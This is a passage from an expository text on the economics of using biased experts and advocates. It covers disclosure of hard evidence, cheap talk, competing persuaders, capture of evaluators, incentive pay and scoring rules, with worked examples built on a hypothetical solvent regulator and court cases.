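The judge decides better by appointing experts herself if they are cheap, but by leaving the parties to hire them if they are expensive, because otherwise nobody would. In this example, the employer's expert doesn't improve her rulings. He changes the outcome only when his testimony contradicts the plaintiff's expert, and in those cases the solvent is equally likely to be harmful or harmless. In another 12 cases out of 100, he finds that the solvent is to blame while the plaintiff's expert finds nothing. The employer hides his finding, which a court-appointed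 expert would have reported, and wins, usually wrongly.

With one expert, the ruling is equally accurate whoever hires him. The plaintiff hides only results that would have lost him the case anyway, so the judge rules as she would have if she had seen them. This depends on her having only two options. If she were setting damages on a scale, she would want to know whether the plaintiff had found nothing or had found something bad. It also depends on the burden of proof falling on the side she already thought less likely to be right, or on her having thought both sides equally likely to be right.

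A criminal case shows what can happen otherwise. Suppose a judge initially gives the accused a 45 percent chance of being innocent, and the prosecutor hires an expert as good as the one she could appoint herself. If the prosecutor discloses nothing, the judge's belief in innocence rises to 58 percent and she acquits. If her own expert had found nothing, her belief would have stayed at 45 percent and she would have convicted.

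In Kim's model, the judge then makes more mistakes overall when the prosecutor hires the expert (34 percent) than when she hires the expert herself (30 percent). But she convicts 12 percent of innocent defendants when the prosecutor hires the expert, compared with 52 percent when she does. A society that minds wrongful convictions much more than wrongful acquittals would therefore prefer the prosecutor's expert. Real criminal courts need far more than a 55 percent chance of guilt to convict, so these figures don't show how large the gap would be in practice.

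Kim's comparison favours court appointment by assuming that the court's expert works as hard as a party's, which avoids the effort problem, and that he reports everything he finds. On the other hand, it limits each party to one expert, so it leaves out the plaintiff who consults a dozen and presents the best. If the parties paid for the court's experts and the judge ignored the expense, she would always appoint two, which would reduce wrong rulings to 25 percent whatever the experts charged.

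### How an opponent affects the search for evidence

A law that forced advocates to reveal all their evidence might also discourage them from looking for it. Xu and Suen (2012), in *Investment in Concealable Information*, point out that a party gains nothing on average from collecting evidence it must reveal. If a judge thinks a claim is 50 percent likely to be true, good results will raise her estimate and bad results will lower it, but it will still average 50 percent. The party has a reason to pay for a search only if it can hide the bad results. A party that is allowed to hide more may therefore collect more evidence and end up revealing more of it.

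In *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017) model experts who pay for their own searches, then show favourable findings and hide the rest. They find that an opponent makes an expert search less when each expert cares equally about every percentage point of the decision-maker's belief.

Suppose the judge starts out 50 percent confident that the solvent is to blame, and evidence about it is always conclusive. Only the plaintiff searches, with a 60 percent chance of success. If he shows nothing, the judge's confidence falls to 29 percent. If he shows her proof, it rises to 100 percent, 71 points higher than if he had stayed silent. Now add an employer who also has a 60 percent chance of success. If both are silent, the employer's silence offsets the plaintiff's and the judge stays at 50 percent, so the plaintiff's proof is worth only 50 points to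 him.

Each party therefore searches less. Suppose a search with success probability *x* takes effort worth *kx*²/2, on a scale where moving the judge from 0 to 100 percent is worth 1. A party that searches alone chooses *x* so that *kx*(2 − *x*) = 1/2. When two opposed parties search, each chooses *x* = 1/(4*k*). If *k* is about 0.595, a plaintiff searching alone succeeds 60 percent of the time, but when the employer also searches, each succeeds only 42 percent of the time. A judge who rules for the more likely side would do better without the employer, since she gets 20 percent of cases wrong with the plaintiff alone and 29 percent wrong with both.

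This doesn't contradict Dewatripont and Tirole's argument for two advocates. Their regulator pays the advocates based on the decision and sets that pay high enough to make both of them search. Here the judge can't promise the parties anything, so they get only what her belief is worth to them.

The result depends heavily on the parties caring equally about every point of belief. This assumption fits a company worried about its reputation better than a litigant who only wants to win. In Kim's model, where parties care only about the ruling, the employer hires an expert only if the plaintiff does, but the plaintiff becomes less willing to hire one when the employer does.

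Timing can also matter. *Dynamic Expert Incentives* (Wong and Yang, 2018) studies two experts on the same side who search for proof over time. If searching is equally burdensome for both, each relies on the other and searches less. If it is less burdensome for one, his failure to produce proof makes the decision-maker increasingly sceptical. That can motivate a colleague who would not have searched alone, because proof would now change the decision-maker's mind by more.

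### When showing or hiding evidence is expensive

Once a party has its evidence, an opponent may also change how much of it the party shows. Kartik and colleagues find in their 2026 paper that the effect depends on whether disclosing or concealing costs more. They assume that each party receives separate evidence, so that one party's result helps predict the other's only through what it reveals about the truth. They also assume, again, that parties value every point of belief equally. If neither disclosing nor concealing costs anything, adding a second party gives the decision-maker a second source but doesn't change what the first party shows.

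Disclosure can be expensive if lawyers have to sort and redact documents, or if the evidence would reveal a trade secret. A party then withholds some results that would help it too little to justify the cost. It knows that its case is better than the decision-maker will infer from its silence. If other people also give evidence, the party discloses less, because it can expect them to partly correct the decision-maker's low opinion.

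Hiding evidence can lead to a fine or a scandal. In 2015, the American road-safety regulator fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. A party that hides evidence despite such risks must be gaining from it, so its case must be worse than people would infer from its silence. Evidence from other parties will tend to expose that weakness, which makes hiding less attractive. Each party therefore discloses more when the others do.

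Both arguments use a theorem that Kartik and colleagues call "information validates the prior". When two people disagree, each expects further evidence to bring the other closer to their own view on average. If a manufacturer is 70 percent sure that its solvent is harmless and the regulator is 30 percent sure, the manufacturer expects a conclusive study to move the regulator to 70 percent on average. It expects a less conclusive study to move the regulator to an average somewhere between 30 and 70 percent.

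When disclosure is costly, adding an opposed expert can discourage disclosure enough to outweigh the benefit of a second source. In an example from Kartik and colleagues, each expert has an 80 percent chance of having evidence. Three in ten results are conclusive, and the rest are right 70 percent of the time. Disclosing a result costs an expert the equivalent of 36 points of the decision-maker's belief. An expert on his own discloses an inconclusive favourable result, because it raises her belief to 70, which is worth 34 after the cost, while silence would leave her at 31. With an opposed expert present, he expects silence to leave her at slightly more than 34, so he withholds the result, and his opponent does the same.

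The decision-maker's average squared error rises from 0.1864 with one expert to 0.19 with two. The loss is small and the example works only by a narrow margin, so it shows that an opponent can do harm but not that the harm is likely to be large. Oddly, raising the cost of disclosure slightly, to 38 points, can undo the loss, because one expert may then stop disclosing altogether and the other goes back to showing his inconclusive results.

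The same reasoning applies to information from other sources. If disclosure is expensive, a decision-maker may learn less overall when she has free access to a mediocre outside source, because the expert discloses less and relies on that source to inform her. If concealment is expensive, more sources always help her. Heavy penalties for hiding evidence could therefore help, but by Xu and Suen's argument, they also reduce the incentive to look for evidence. Penalties are safer where the parties already have the evidence, as a manufacturer has its own accident records.

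### When a second advocate helps

A decision-maker choosing a second advocate must also consider whether both are likely to have evidence at the same time. *On the Optimality of Diverse Expert Panels in Persuasion Games*, by Bhattacharya, Goltsman and Mukherjee, shows that opposed experts are the best choice only if the correlation between one being informed and the other being informed is high enough.

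The table uses the solvent report to illustrate this. It compares an opposed pair, the manufacturer and the union, with two manufacturers who both want the regulator to think the solvent is harmless. Each party has a 60 percent chance of holding the report, and disclosure is free. The entries show the typical (root-mean-square) gap, in percentage points, between the regulator's estimate and the figure in the report.

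| Who may show the report | Both have it or neither does | Each has it independently |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer and union | 18 | 18 |
| Two manufacturers | 22 | 16 |

If both parties always have the report at the same time, a second manufacturer discloses nothing more, while the union shows whatever the first manufacturer hides. If two manufacturers get the report independently, there is an 84 percent chance that at least one has it. The regulator therefore becomes much more suspicious when neither shows it, and the manufacturers withhold only figures below 29.

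An opposing advocate is most useful when both sides already have the same hard evidence and can show it cheaply, and more useful still if hiding it is risky or if the decision-maker would not otherwise notice what was missing. An opponent may do harm when the parties must pay for their own searches or when disclosure is expensive, because each can rely on the other to make its own silence less damaging. The decision-maker may then do better to hear one advocate who is known to be well informed, and to treat any silence as evidence against that advocate's case.

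## Claims the decision-maker cannot verify

A manufacturer with a good test report can prove the result by showing the report, but experts often have no such proof. A toxicologist may know roughly where the safe limit for the solvent lies, but the regulator cannot check his claim. Economists call this kind of information soft, and they call claims about it *cheap talk* if the expert gives up nothing by making them.

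Suppose the right limit is somewhere between 0 and 100 parts per million (ppm), and the regulator thinks every value is equally likely. The manufacturer's toxicologist knows the right value but wants the limit to be 2.5 ppm higher. If the regulator took his figure at face value, he would add 2.5. If she subtracted 2.5 to correct for this, he would add 5, and so on. She therefore can't rely on any exact figure he gives.

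*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a biased expert can still tell the regulator something if he is vague. In equilibrium, he in effect tells her only which of several ranges contains the right limit. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) works out the ranges for an expert who wants the limit set 2.5 too high: 0 to 10, 10 to 30, 30 to 60 and 60 to 100. The regulator sets the limit at the middle of the range he names, which is 5, 20, 45 or 80. If the right limit is exactly 10, he wants 12.5, which is halfway between 5 and 20, so he doesn't mind which of the first two ranges he names. Below 10 he prefers a limit of 5 and above 10 he prefers 20, so he names the correct range.

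The ranges get wider towards the top because he is tempted to exaggerate upwards, and a high claim is believable only if it is vague. If his bias is *b*, and a cut-off separates a range of width *w* from a higher one of width *w*′, he is indifferent between the two ranges at the cut-off when *b* + *w*/2 = *w*′/2 − *b*. Each range must therefore be 4*b* wider than the one below it, which limits how many fit on the scale. The table shows the most he can convey, with the typical (root-mean-square) error in the limit she sets.

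| Expert's bias (ppm) | Ranges he can distinguish | Typical error (ppm) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5.7 |
| 2.5 | 4 | 9.1 |
| 5 | 3 | 12.6 |
| 11.1 | 2 | 18.2 |
| 25 or more | 1 | 28.9 |

If his bias is 25 ppm or more, she does no better than if she had not asked him. If she knew he had a report she could check, she would learn the exact value through unravelling, however biased he was.

The toxicologist is also worse off because he can't prove what he knows. The regulator adjusts for his bias, so on average he doesn't get the extra 2.5 ppm he wants, and her errors hurt him as much as they hurt her.

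### A second expert

The regulator might ask a second expert who also knows the right limit. In Krishna and Morgan's model, the experts speak in turn, and the second hears what the first said.

Suppose the second expert works for a trade association and wants the limit to be 11.1 ppm too high, while the toxicologist still wants it 2.5 ppm too high. The regulator can do no better than to ignore the second expert. For example, if she still distinguishes four ranges but uses both experts' advice, her typical error is at least 15.7 ppm, compared with 9.1 ppm if she listens only to the toxicologist. When two possible limits are close together, both experts prefer the higher one, so the toxicologist can exaggerate and rely on the second expert to back him up. The ranges must still widen by at least 10 ppm at each step, and by 44 ppm where the second expert's advice is decisive. With four ranges,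 this narrows the lower ones and leaves a top range from 34 to 100 ppm. Krishna and Morgan compare this to Gresham's law, with bad advice driving out good.

A second expert with the opposite bias helps. Suppose the toxicologist wants the limit 10 ppm too high, and a union expert, who wants it too low, speaks first. The regulator adopts the union expert's figure unless the toxicologist asks for a limit at least 20 ppm higher, which is twice his bias.

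If the right limit is 40 ppm, the toxicologist would ideally like 50. When the union reports 40, he could get 60 or more by objecting, which is no better for him than 40, so he agrees. When the union reports 35, he can object and get 55, which he much prefers. The union's attempt to lower the limit has then raised it from 40 to 55 ppm, so the union does better to tell the truth.

This works no matter how biased the union is. It fails only when the right limit is above 80, because the limit requested in the objection would have to exceed 100, which the regulator knows can't be right. She then learns only that the right limit is above 80, and she sets it at 90. Her typical error is 2.6 ppm, compared with 17.6 if she listened only to the toxicologist.

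The regulator learns nothing when both experts are extremists, for the same reason. If the toxicologist wanted the limit 50 ppm too high, his objection would have to ask for 100 ppm more than the union's figure, so the union would have nothing to fear from him. An extremist can be useful alongside a moderate, but only if the moderate speaks second, because the second speaker's objection keeps the first one honest. The published version, *A Model of Expertise* (2001), adds that a longer debate, in which experts with opposite biases can rebut each other, may bring out the whole truth.

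These results describe the most the regulator could learn. They assume that both experts know the exact answer and that everyone knows how biased they are. In theory, she could learn everything even from two experts who share a bias. She would have them report at the same time and adopt the lower figure, so that neither could raise the limit alone. But Krishna and Morgan point out that this fails if the experts' information contains even tiny errors.

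Real experts usually know different things, which is another reason to consult several. But a second adviser can make the first less honest, as Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025) show in *The Choice of Political Advisors*. In a simplified version of their model, a leader and her advisers each hold one equally reliable yes-or-no clue about the right choice on a scale of 0 to 100. An adviser's bias is the distance between the choice he wants and the one that is right for her. If she consults one adviser, lying about his clue moves her decision by 25 points. If his bias is below 12.5, a lie would leave the decision further from the one he wants, so he tells the truth. If she consults two, each clue counts for less and a lie moves her decision by only 20 points, so an adviser with a bias of 11 will now lie. Migrow and colleagues conclude that a leader may do better to drop a loyal but poorly informed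 adviser to keep a better-informed, more biased one honest.

### Decisions with several parts

Two biased experts can sometimes reveal everything if the decision has more than one part. Suppose the regulator must choose both the exposure limit and the date it takes effect. The union wants a lower limit than she does but agrees with her about the date. The manufacturer wants a later date but agrees with her about the limit. She can ask the manufacturer about the limit and the union about the date, and neither has a reason to lie.

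*Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini 1999) shows that this works even when the interests don't divide neatly. A manufacturer that wants both a higher limit and a later date may have no stake in how she trades one off against the other, so she can believe what it tells her about the trade-off. She can combine this with what she learns from the union as long as the two experts are biased about different things, meaning that their biases don't lie along the same line, in the same or opposite directions. According to the published version (2002), this holds however large the conflict of interest is.

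This depends on her being free to choose any combination of answers. *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces* (Ambrus and Takahashi, 2008) gives the example of a policymaker dividing a fixed budget between education, the military and health. A left-wing analyst wants too much spent on education, and a right-wing analyst wants too much spent on the military. She would rely on the right-wing analyst for the education figure and the left-wing analyst for the military figure. But if one of them lies, the two figures may add up to more than the budget. She then knows that one of them lied, but not which, and she still has to choose a budget she can afford. If the biases are large and point in sufficiently different directions, sometimes every affordable budget would reward one of the analysts for lying, so she can't always get the truth. She can get it if the biases are small compared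 with the range of possible budgets.

Ambrus and Takahashi also find that full honesty can require the decision-maker to react drastically to tiny disagreements between experts, which is unrealistic. Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger (2019), in *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk*, prove a more optimistic result for a setting where she is also unsure of the experts' biases: if full honesty is possible, it is possible with only small punishments for small deviations.

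### When the parties design the tests

A party may also be able to choose how a test works, even if it can't hide or alter the result. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the solvent is harmless, and will approve it if that chance reaches 50 percent. The manufacturer designs a study that a harmless solvent always passes and a harmful one passes three times in seven. Out of 100 such solvents, all 30 harmless ones pass and so do 30 of the 70 harmful ones. A pass therefore raises her estimate of the chance that a solvent is harmless to exactly 50 percent, so she approves 60 solvents, half of them wrongly. She would also have made 30 mistakes by rejecting everything without the study.

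If the union can commission any further test it likes, it gains from one that casts a little more doubt on most of the solvents that passed, because the decision-maker's belief then falls below 50 percent for those solvents. The manufacturer gains from a test that clears some of the solvents she would otherwise reject. As long as she has any doubt, one of the two parties has a reason to test further, so they stop only when she knows the truth.

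Competition doesn't always work this well. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) compare parties that compete with parties that collude by choosing their tests together for their joint benefit. Competition is certain to be at least as informative as collusion, whatever the parties want, only if each party can raise the total information to any higher level on its own, given what the others are doing. If competing parties revealed less than they would by colluding, at least one of them would prefer the collusive result and, under this condition, could bring it about by doing more tests itself.

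The condition fails if only the manufacturer has access to the factories' health records, or if the union can afford only a crude survey. Competition might then leave the regulator with less information than collusion would.

The experiment in Wu and Ye (2021), also titled *Competition in Persuasion*, compared one person designing a test with two people who had opposed interests and designed tests in turn. The pair revealed more in total, as the theory predicts, but much less than the whole truth. Most of the improvement came from the second person's test, and little came from changes in the first person's behavior.

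### Evidence that can be manufactured

Some evidence falls between cheap talk and hard evidence because a party can distort it, but only at a cost. For example, an expert may charge more to defend a less plausible figure. In *Accuracy Versus Falsification Costs*, Emons and Fluet ask how many of two parties a judge should hear when both know the truth and can distort it.

Suppose a worker sues for damages. Overstating them by $10,000 costs him $5,000 in extra expert work, and the cost rises with the square of the overstatement. If only he testifies, he overstates by $10,000, because beyond that each extra dollar he claims costs him more than a dollar. The judge expects this and subtracts $10,000, so she awards the right amount and he has wasted $5,000. He can't save the money by being honest, because she would still subtract $10,000.

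If the employer testifies too, the judge can average their figures. Each figure then counts for half as much, so each side distorts its figure by only $5,000, which costs it $1,250. The errors cancel out, and the total waste falls from $5,000 to $2,500. Hearing the employer is worthwhile if presenting his case costs less than $2,500, not counting what he spends on distortion. If the judge already has a good idea of the damages and testimony is expensive, she should hear nobody.

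Emons and Fluet also find that both sides may tell the truth if they testify in turn, because if the first exaggerated, the second would too. All of this requires the judge to know what it costs each side to distort the evidence. If exaggerating costs one expert less than the judge realises, she will correct his figure by too little.

### Rival readings of the same data

Sometimes everyone has the same evidence but disagrees about what it means. In trials over company mergers, for instance, each side's economist builds a model to predict how the merger will affect prices, and the court has to choose between the models even though it couldn't build one itself. Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016), in *Adversarial Decision-Making*, study this kind of contest.

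If the court could always tell which model fitted the data better, both sides would have to propose the best-fitting one, since any slanted model would lose to a less slanted one. If the court sometimes misjudges the fit, both sides have a reason to slant their models, because a more extreme model is less likely to win but gives its side a better result if it does.

Froeb and colleagues calculate an example, restated here as damages between zero and $1 million. One piece of evidence points to $200,000 and the other to $500,000, and the best-fitting model gives $349,000. The plaintiff's expert proposes $507,000 and the defendant's $253,000. The court chooses the plaintiff's model 43 percent of the time, so the average award is $362,000.

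The average award is slightly biased, by $13,000, towards the plaintiff, who has the weaker case and the more extreme model. His expert also has a reason to present the data as uninformative, because that makes it easier to explain why they lie so far from his figure. Any single award, however, is either $158,000 too high or $96,000 too low. If the court awarded an average of the two figures, weighted by how well each model fitted, the bias would remain but the large errors in single awards would disappear.

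More data would help, and so would a judge who was better at evaluating the models. An opposing expert can help her evaluate them by pointing to something she can check. If the plaintiff's model implies that prices rose by 10 percent after a similar merger last year, and sales records show that they didn't, the judge can trust the model less without understanding how it works. When neither side can offer a check like this, she needs to know how biased each expert is and how easily each can exaggerate, and often she won't know either of these things.

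## How strongly to reward an evaluator

A decision-maker usually can't change how biased an expert is or how easily he can exaggerate, but she may be able to choose how he is paid. Suppose a regulator wants an *evaluator*, someone who reports on the quality or safety of a product, to test a new solvent before it goes on sale. A flat fee gives him no reason to slant his report, but also no reason to test the solvent properly. If his pay varies a lot with what he reports, he may work harder, but he also has a stake in the answer, so the regulator has to discount his report.

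How bad this trade-off is depends on what the regulator rewards. Rewarding an evaluator for a particular verdict, such as with repeat business from manufacturers whose products he passes, motivates him to work only if the regulator would decide the other way without evidence. Opposed advocates are in this position, since each loses unless it finds evidence for its side. But an evaluator whose word is enough to pass a product can collect the reward without testing it. Rewarding him for each fault he documents gives him a reason to look for faults, but also to invent them. Rewarding accuracy avoids both problems, but the regulator can give that reward only once she knows whether he was right.

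### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a product is unsafe with probability 0.2. An evaluator can spend 1 on a thorough test, which finds the fault in an unsafe product 70 percent of the time and never finds one in a safe product. If he doesn't test, he finds nothing. He then either documents a fault or issues a clean report.

A test leads to a documented fault 14 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.7). To make the test worth its cost, the regulator must therefore pay the evaluator at least 1/0.14, or 7.14, more for a documented fault than for a clean report. Only this difference affects whether the test is worthwhile for him, so she could pay 7.14 for a fault and nothing for a clean report, or 12.14 and 5, though the second would cost her more.

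The same gap also gives him a reason to invent a fault when he hasn't found one. He will stay honest only if the gap is no larger than the penalty he expects for inventing a fault. If the regulator catches half of all invented faults, the penalty for each one she catches must be at least 14.3. If the most he can lose is 10, his expected penalty is at most 5. Any gap large enough to make him test is larger than that, so no payment will get him both to test and to report honestly.

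The table shows how much a clean report should reassure her.

| What the evaluator does | Chance of a clean report | Risk that the product is unsafe after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and reports honestly | 86% | 7% |
| Doesn't test | 100% | 20% |
| Tests but hides any fault | 100% | 20% |
| Equally likely to test honestly or not at all | 93% | 14% |

The reports look the same in every row, so she has to judge from his incentives which row she is in.

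Incentives have to be stronger when faults are rarer. If only 2 percent of products were unsafe, an evaluator would have to be paid 71 more for documenting a fault than for a clean report, and the expected penalty for inventing a fault would have to be at least as large. A bounty is therefore hardest to use for products that are nearly always safe, even if missing a fault would be disastrous.

### When the evaluated party can pay too

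So far only the regulator has paid the evaluator. If the manufacturer can promise him future work worth 5 in return for a clean report, the gap of 7.14 shrinks to 2.14 and he stops testing. *Capture* is the influence that an evaluated party gains over its evaluator through money, future business or access. A flat fee gives little protection against capture, because an evaluator who happened to find a fault would hide it in return for any favour, unless he feared getting caught or cared about the consequences.

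*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) models capture with three parties: a firm, an agency that regulates it, and a legislature that relies on the agency for information. The agency sometimes finds proof that the firm's costs are low, which would let the legislature pay the firm less.

Suppose the government pays a factory to clean up its waste. The job costs the factory either $2 million or $5 million, and only the factory knows which. A fixed price of $5 million gives a low-cost factory a profit of $3 million, which it will lose if an inspector shows the government proof of its real costs. The factory would spend up to $3 million to keep him quiet. Favours are an inefficient way to pay someone, partly because of the legal risk, so suppose the factory has to spend $1.50 to give the inspector something he values at $1. The most it can offer is then worth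 $2 million to him, and the government can match that with a $2 million bonus for the proof.

A cheaper solution is to reduce what the factory has at stake. If the government pays $1 million plus 80 percent of the factory's costs, a high-cost factory still breaks even, but a low-cost one makes a profit of only $600,000. A bonus of $400,000 is now enough to keep the inspector honest. But the factory keeps only 20 cents of every dollar it saves, so it has less reason to cut costs.

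The threat of capture favours low-powered incentives for the firm, but it makes the inspector's pay more high-powered, because he now needs a bonus for reporting damaging evidence. In Laffont and Tirole's model, a flat salary is enough for the inspector only if nobody can bribe him, and even then only because the model takes his effort as given.

Tirole gives separate reasons why officials usually have low-powered pay. Their performance is hard to measure, and they often have nobody to compare it with. Weak formal incentives make capture a greater worry, and he sees rigid bureaucratic rules as a response. If decisions depend less on what an official reports, outsiders have less reason to influence him. By the same logic, a manufacturer has more to gain from capturing an evaluator if one bad report would take its solvent off the market than if it would only lead to a second test. However,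 relying on a second test also means the regulator makes less use of honest reports. Reimbursing costs does not always prevent corruption either. Tirole notes that it may make the auditors who measure those costs more attractive targets.

Laffont and Tirole write that outright bribes are uncommon but that the hope of a later job in the industry is widespread. They quote J. Ronald Fox, a former assistant secretary of defense, who warned that officers might damage their chances of a second career by being too strict with contractors. No contract mentions this reward, so a decision-maker can easily overlook it.

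A group has more influence over an evaluator when it wants information hidden than when it wants it published. A manufacturer may pay an evaluator to keep a fault secret, but a consumer group has no need to pay the evaluator to publish a fault it was going to report anyway. Opposed groups don't necessarily offset each other's influence, because both may gain from hiding information. In Laffont and Tirole's model, a polluting firm wants to hide proof from the legislature that its costs are low, to protect its profit. Environmentalists want to hide proof that its costs are high, because a high-cost firm produces less, and so pollutes less, when the legislature is unsure of its costs.

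### Work that nobody can measure

A bounty for documented faults also affects which faults the evaluator looks for. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied jobs in which the employer can measure only some of the tasks. In their example, teachers whose pay depends on pupils' test scores may spend more time on the basic skills in the tests and less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

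Suppose the evaluator enjoys his work enough to put in ten days on a flat fee, and doesn't mind how he divides them. He can run a checklist of standard tests, which the regulator can count, or look for unexpected dangers, which is work she can't measure. She needs both, and the value of the evaluation is the days spent on one multiplied by the days spent on the other. On a flat fee, he follows her instructions and spends five days on each, for a value of 25. If she adds even a small bonus for each standard test, he spends all his time on the checklist, and the value falls to zero even if he now works fifteen days instead of ten.

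Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is best in this situation, even if the worker doesn't mind risk and the measured task is worth rewarding in itself. The proof requires that the unmeasured task be essential and that time spent on one task take time away from the other. A bonus for the standard tests would do less harm, and might help, if those tests made it easier to spot unexpected dangers.

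The case for flat pay also requires that the worker do a reasonable amount without a bonus. The evaluator in the worked example did nothing on a flat fee, so paying him one would be pointless. The case is therefore much stronger for evaluators who care about their work. If a regulator can't tell whether an evaluator cares, neither flat pay nor a bonus is a safe choice.

Holmstrom and Milgrom cite evidence that employers behave roughly as the theory predicts. Electronics companies tended to employ their own salespeople, rather than use independent agents, where individual sales were hard to measure. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90 percent of each extra dollar of sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentives. Franchisees also own the long-term value of their business, so they have a reason not to sacrifice it for quick sales.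 Other explanations could fit these patterns, and none of the people studied were evaluators.

A regulator could keep strong incentives for the measurable work by paying one evaluator per standard test and another a salary to look for surprises. She can also restrict what else the salaried evaluator does. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, employers should limit outside activities most strictly when they can't measure and reward the main job, because they have no other way to keep the worker's attention on it. This is a reason to stop a salaried evaluator from consulting on the side, even for companies he doesn't evaluate.

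### Using an evaluator's own opinions

An evaluator who cares about the decision may work without a bonus, and the regulator can sometimes make him work harder by limiting what he is allowed to recommend. *The Economics of Clear Advice and Extreme Options* (Szalay, 2005) shows why forbidding a cautious middle answer can help.

In his example, restated for the solvent, there is a 3/8 chance that the right decision is to allow it, a 1/4 chance that it is to restrict it, and a 3/8 chance that it is to ban it. The evaluator and the regulator each lose 4 if the decision is one step away from the right one, and 16 if it is two steps away. If the evaluator doesn't investigate, he recommends a restriction and expects to lose 3. Finding out the right decision would save him that loss, so he won't investigate if doing so costs him more than 3.

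If the regulator rules out restriction, an ignorant evaluator has to gamble on one of the extremes and expects to lose 7. An informed one expects to lose only 1, because he goes wrong only when restriction would have been right, so finding out the truth is now worth 6 to him. When the investigation costs between 3 and 4, the rule makes the regulator and evaluator better off in total. When it costs between 4 and 6, the evaluator still investigates, but the extra effort and the occasional wrong decision outweigh the benefit. The regulator also has to stick to the rule even after the evaluator reports that restriction would be best.

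A difference of opinion can motivate an evaluator too. In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2009) consider an adviser who wants the same thing as the decision-maker but starts with a different belief about the facts. Suppose a regulator's best guess for the safe exposure limit is 50 ppm, with a standard deviation of 20. A study's error would have the same standard deviation, so anyone who sees the result should move halfway to it from their initial guess. The regulator and her adviser both want to minimise the squared error in the limit she sets.

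An adviser who shares her guess expects a study to cut the squared error from 400 to 200, a gain of 200. An adviser whose own guess is 70 thinks she will set the limit 20 too low without a study, so he expects a squared error of 800. With a study, he expects the limit to be only 10 too low and the squared error to be 300. He therefore expects a gain of 500, so he will search harder for a study than the first adviser will.

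But he may not show her what he finds. Suppose she thinks he has a 60 percent chance of completing a study. By Che and Kartik's formulas, he will hide any result between about 2 and 42 ppm. If the result is below 2 ppm, even he thinks the limit should be well below what she would choose without the study, so he shows it. When he shows her nothing, she suspects that he is hiding a low result and sets the limit at about 46 ppm. He wants to avoid that suspicion, which gives him a further reason to search, and a study is now worth at least 677 to him.

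Che and Kartik prove that the decision-maker does better with an adviser who disagrees slightly than with one who fully agrees. When the disagreement is small, the adviser hides very little, and his extra effort more than makes up for what he hides. Larger disagreements may or may not be worthwhile.

The result doesn't carry over to an adviser who merely wants something different. If he shared her guess of 50 but wanted the limit set 20 higher for his own benefit, he would not expect a study to change her mind in his favour. If he couldn't hide the results, a study would be worth 200 to him, the same as to an adviser who agreed with her completely. An adviser whose guess differed from hers would also lose his extra motivation if he set the limit himself, since he would have no one to persuade.

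An adviser's strong opinions become a problem if the decision-maker can't check the evidence. *Producing and Manipulating Information* (Dur and Swank, 2001) compares an adviser who cares about policy with a paid consultant who doesn't. The adviser studies a project and recommends for or against it. The harder he works, the more likely his findings are to be informative, but neither he nor the policymaker can tell whether they are.

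In the following example, the policymaker thinks the project is worth 20 on average, but it could be worth anything from −80 to 120. Without advice, she would go ahead.

| Adviser's own estimate of the average value | Chance that his findings are informative | Policymaker's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20, the same as hers | 78% | 30.7 |
| 10 | 82% | 31.4 |
| 0, neutral | 83% | 30.8 |

The neutral adviser works hardest, because he is least sure what to recommend without evidence. But he sometimes advises against projects that the policymaker would want. The best adviser leans in her direction, but less strongly than she does. In Dur and Swank's model, a consultant with the best possible contract does exactly as well as the adviser in the first row, so the moderate adviser does better than the consultant even if both cost the same. The advantage is small in this example, however, and the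 policymaker has to know each adviser's leanings to choose the right one.

The revised version of *Producing and Manipulating Information* (Dur and Swank, 2003) shows that the best choice of adviser changes if the evidence is hard and the adviser can't hide it. If the policymaker would go ahead with a project without evidence, she should choose a strong opponent of it, because he is the most eager to find evidence and she doesn't have to trust his judgement. She should choose a moderate ally when she has to take the adviser's word.

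### Punishing concealment

A regulator who tries to combine the advantages of both, by hiring a biased expert and punishing him for hiding anything, may give him less reason to search. In the extreme case, Xu and Suen find that an interested party that must reveal everything has no reason to search at all. They also find that moderate penalties can be counterproductive.

Suppose a manufacturer wants the regulator to think its solvent is harmless. She starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that it is, and any result the manufacturer gets is right 80 percent of the time. If hiding a bad result hurts the manufacturer as much as a 10-point drop in her belief, then with suitable search costs it will get a result 91 percent of the time and hide 40 percent of the bad ones. If she raises the penalty for hiding to 15 points, it will get a result only 68 percent of the time and hide 93 percent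 of the bad ones.

The manufacturer hides more because she has become less suspicious of silence. She knows the manufacturer now searches less, so its silence more often means it has nothing to show. If the manufacturer lost 30 points or more by hiding, it would not search at all.

These figures depend on how search costs rise with effort, and they assume that the manufacturer values every point of belief equally. They also apply only to a party that earns nothing for the search itself. The evaluator with a bounty is paid for each fault he documents, so forcing him to publish everything would not discourage him from searching.

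### Paying for accuracy

If the truth will eventually come out, the regulator can ask the evaluator for a probability and later pay him according to how close it was. A *proper scoring rule* is a payment formula under which he can expect to earn the most by reporting what he believes.

The quadratic rule is a common example. Suppose he reports a probability *r* that the product is unsafe, and she later pays him 10 × (1 − *r*²) if it turns out safe and 10 × (1 − (1 − *r*)²) if it turns out unsafe. If he believes the risk is 20 percent and says so, he expects to earn 8.40. If he says 5 percent to please the manufacturer, he expects to earn 8.18. Whatever he believes the risk to be, he expects to earn the most by reporting that belief.

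An evaluator who has done no work can honestly report 20 percent, so a payment rule has to reward work as well as honesty. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out that all proper rules reward accurate reporting of a belief, but differ in how strongly they encourage people to improve it. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020) looks for the rule with the largest gap between what an informed and an uninformed forecaster expect to earn. In the worked example, testing raises the evaluator's expected pay under the quadratic rule from 8.40 to 9.44. The gain of 1.04 just covers the test's cost of 1, but the regulator pays 9.44 on average to have the test done.

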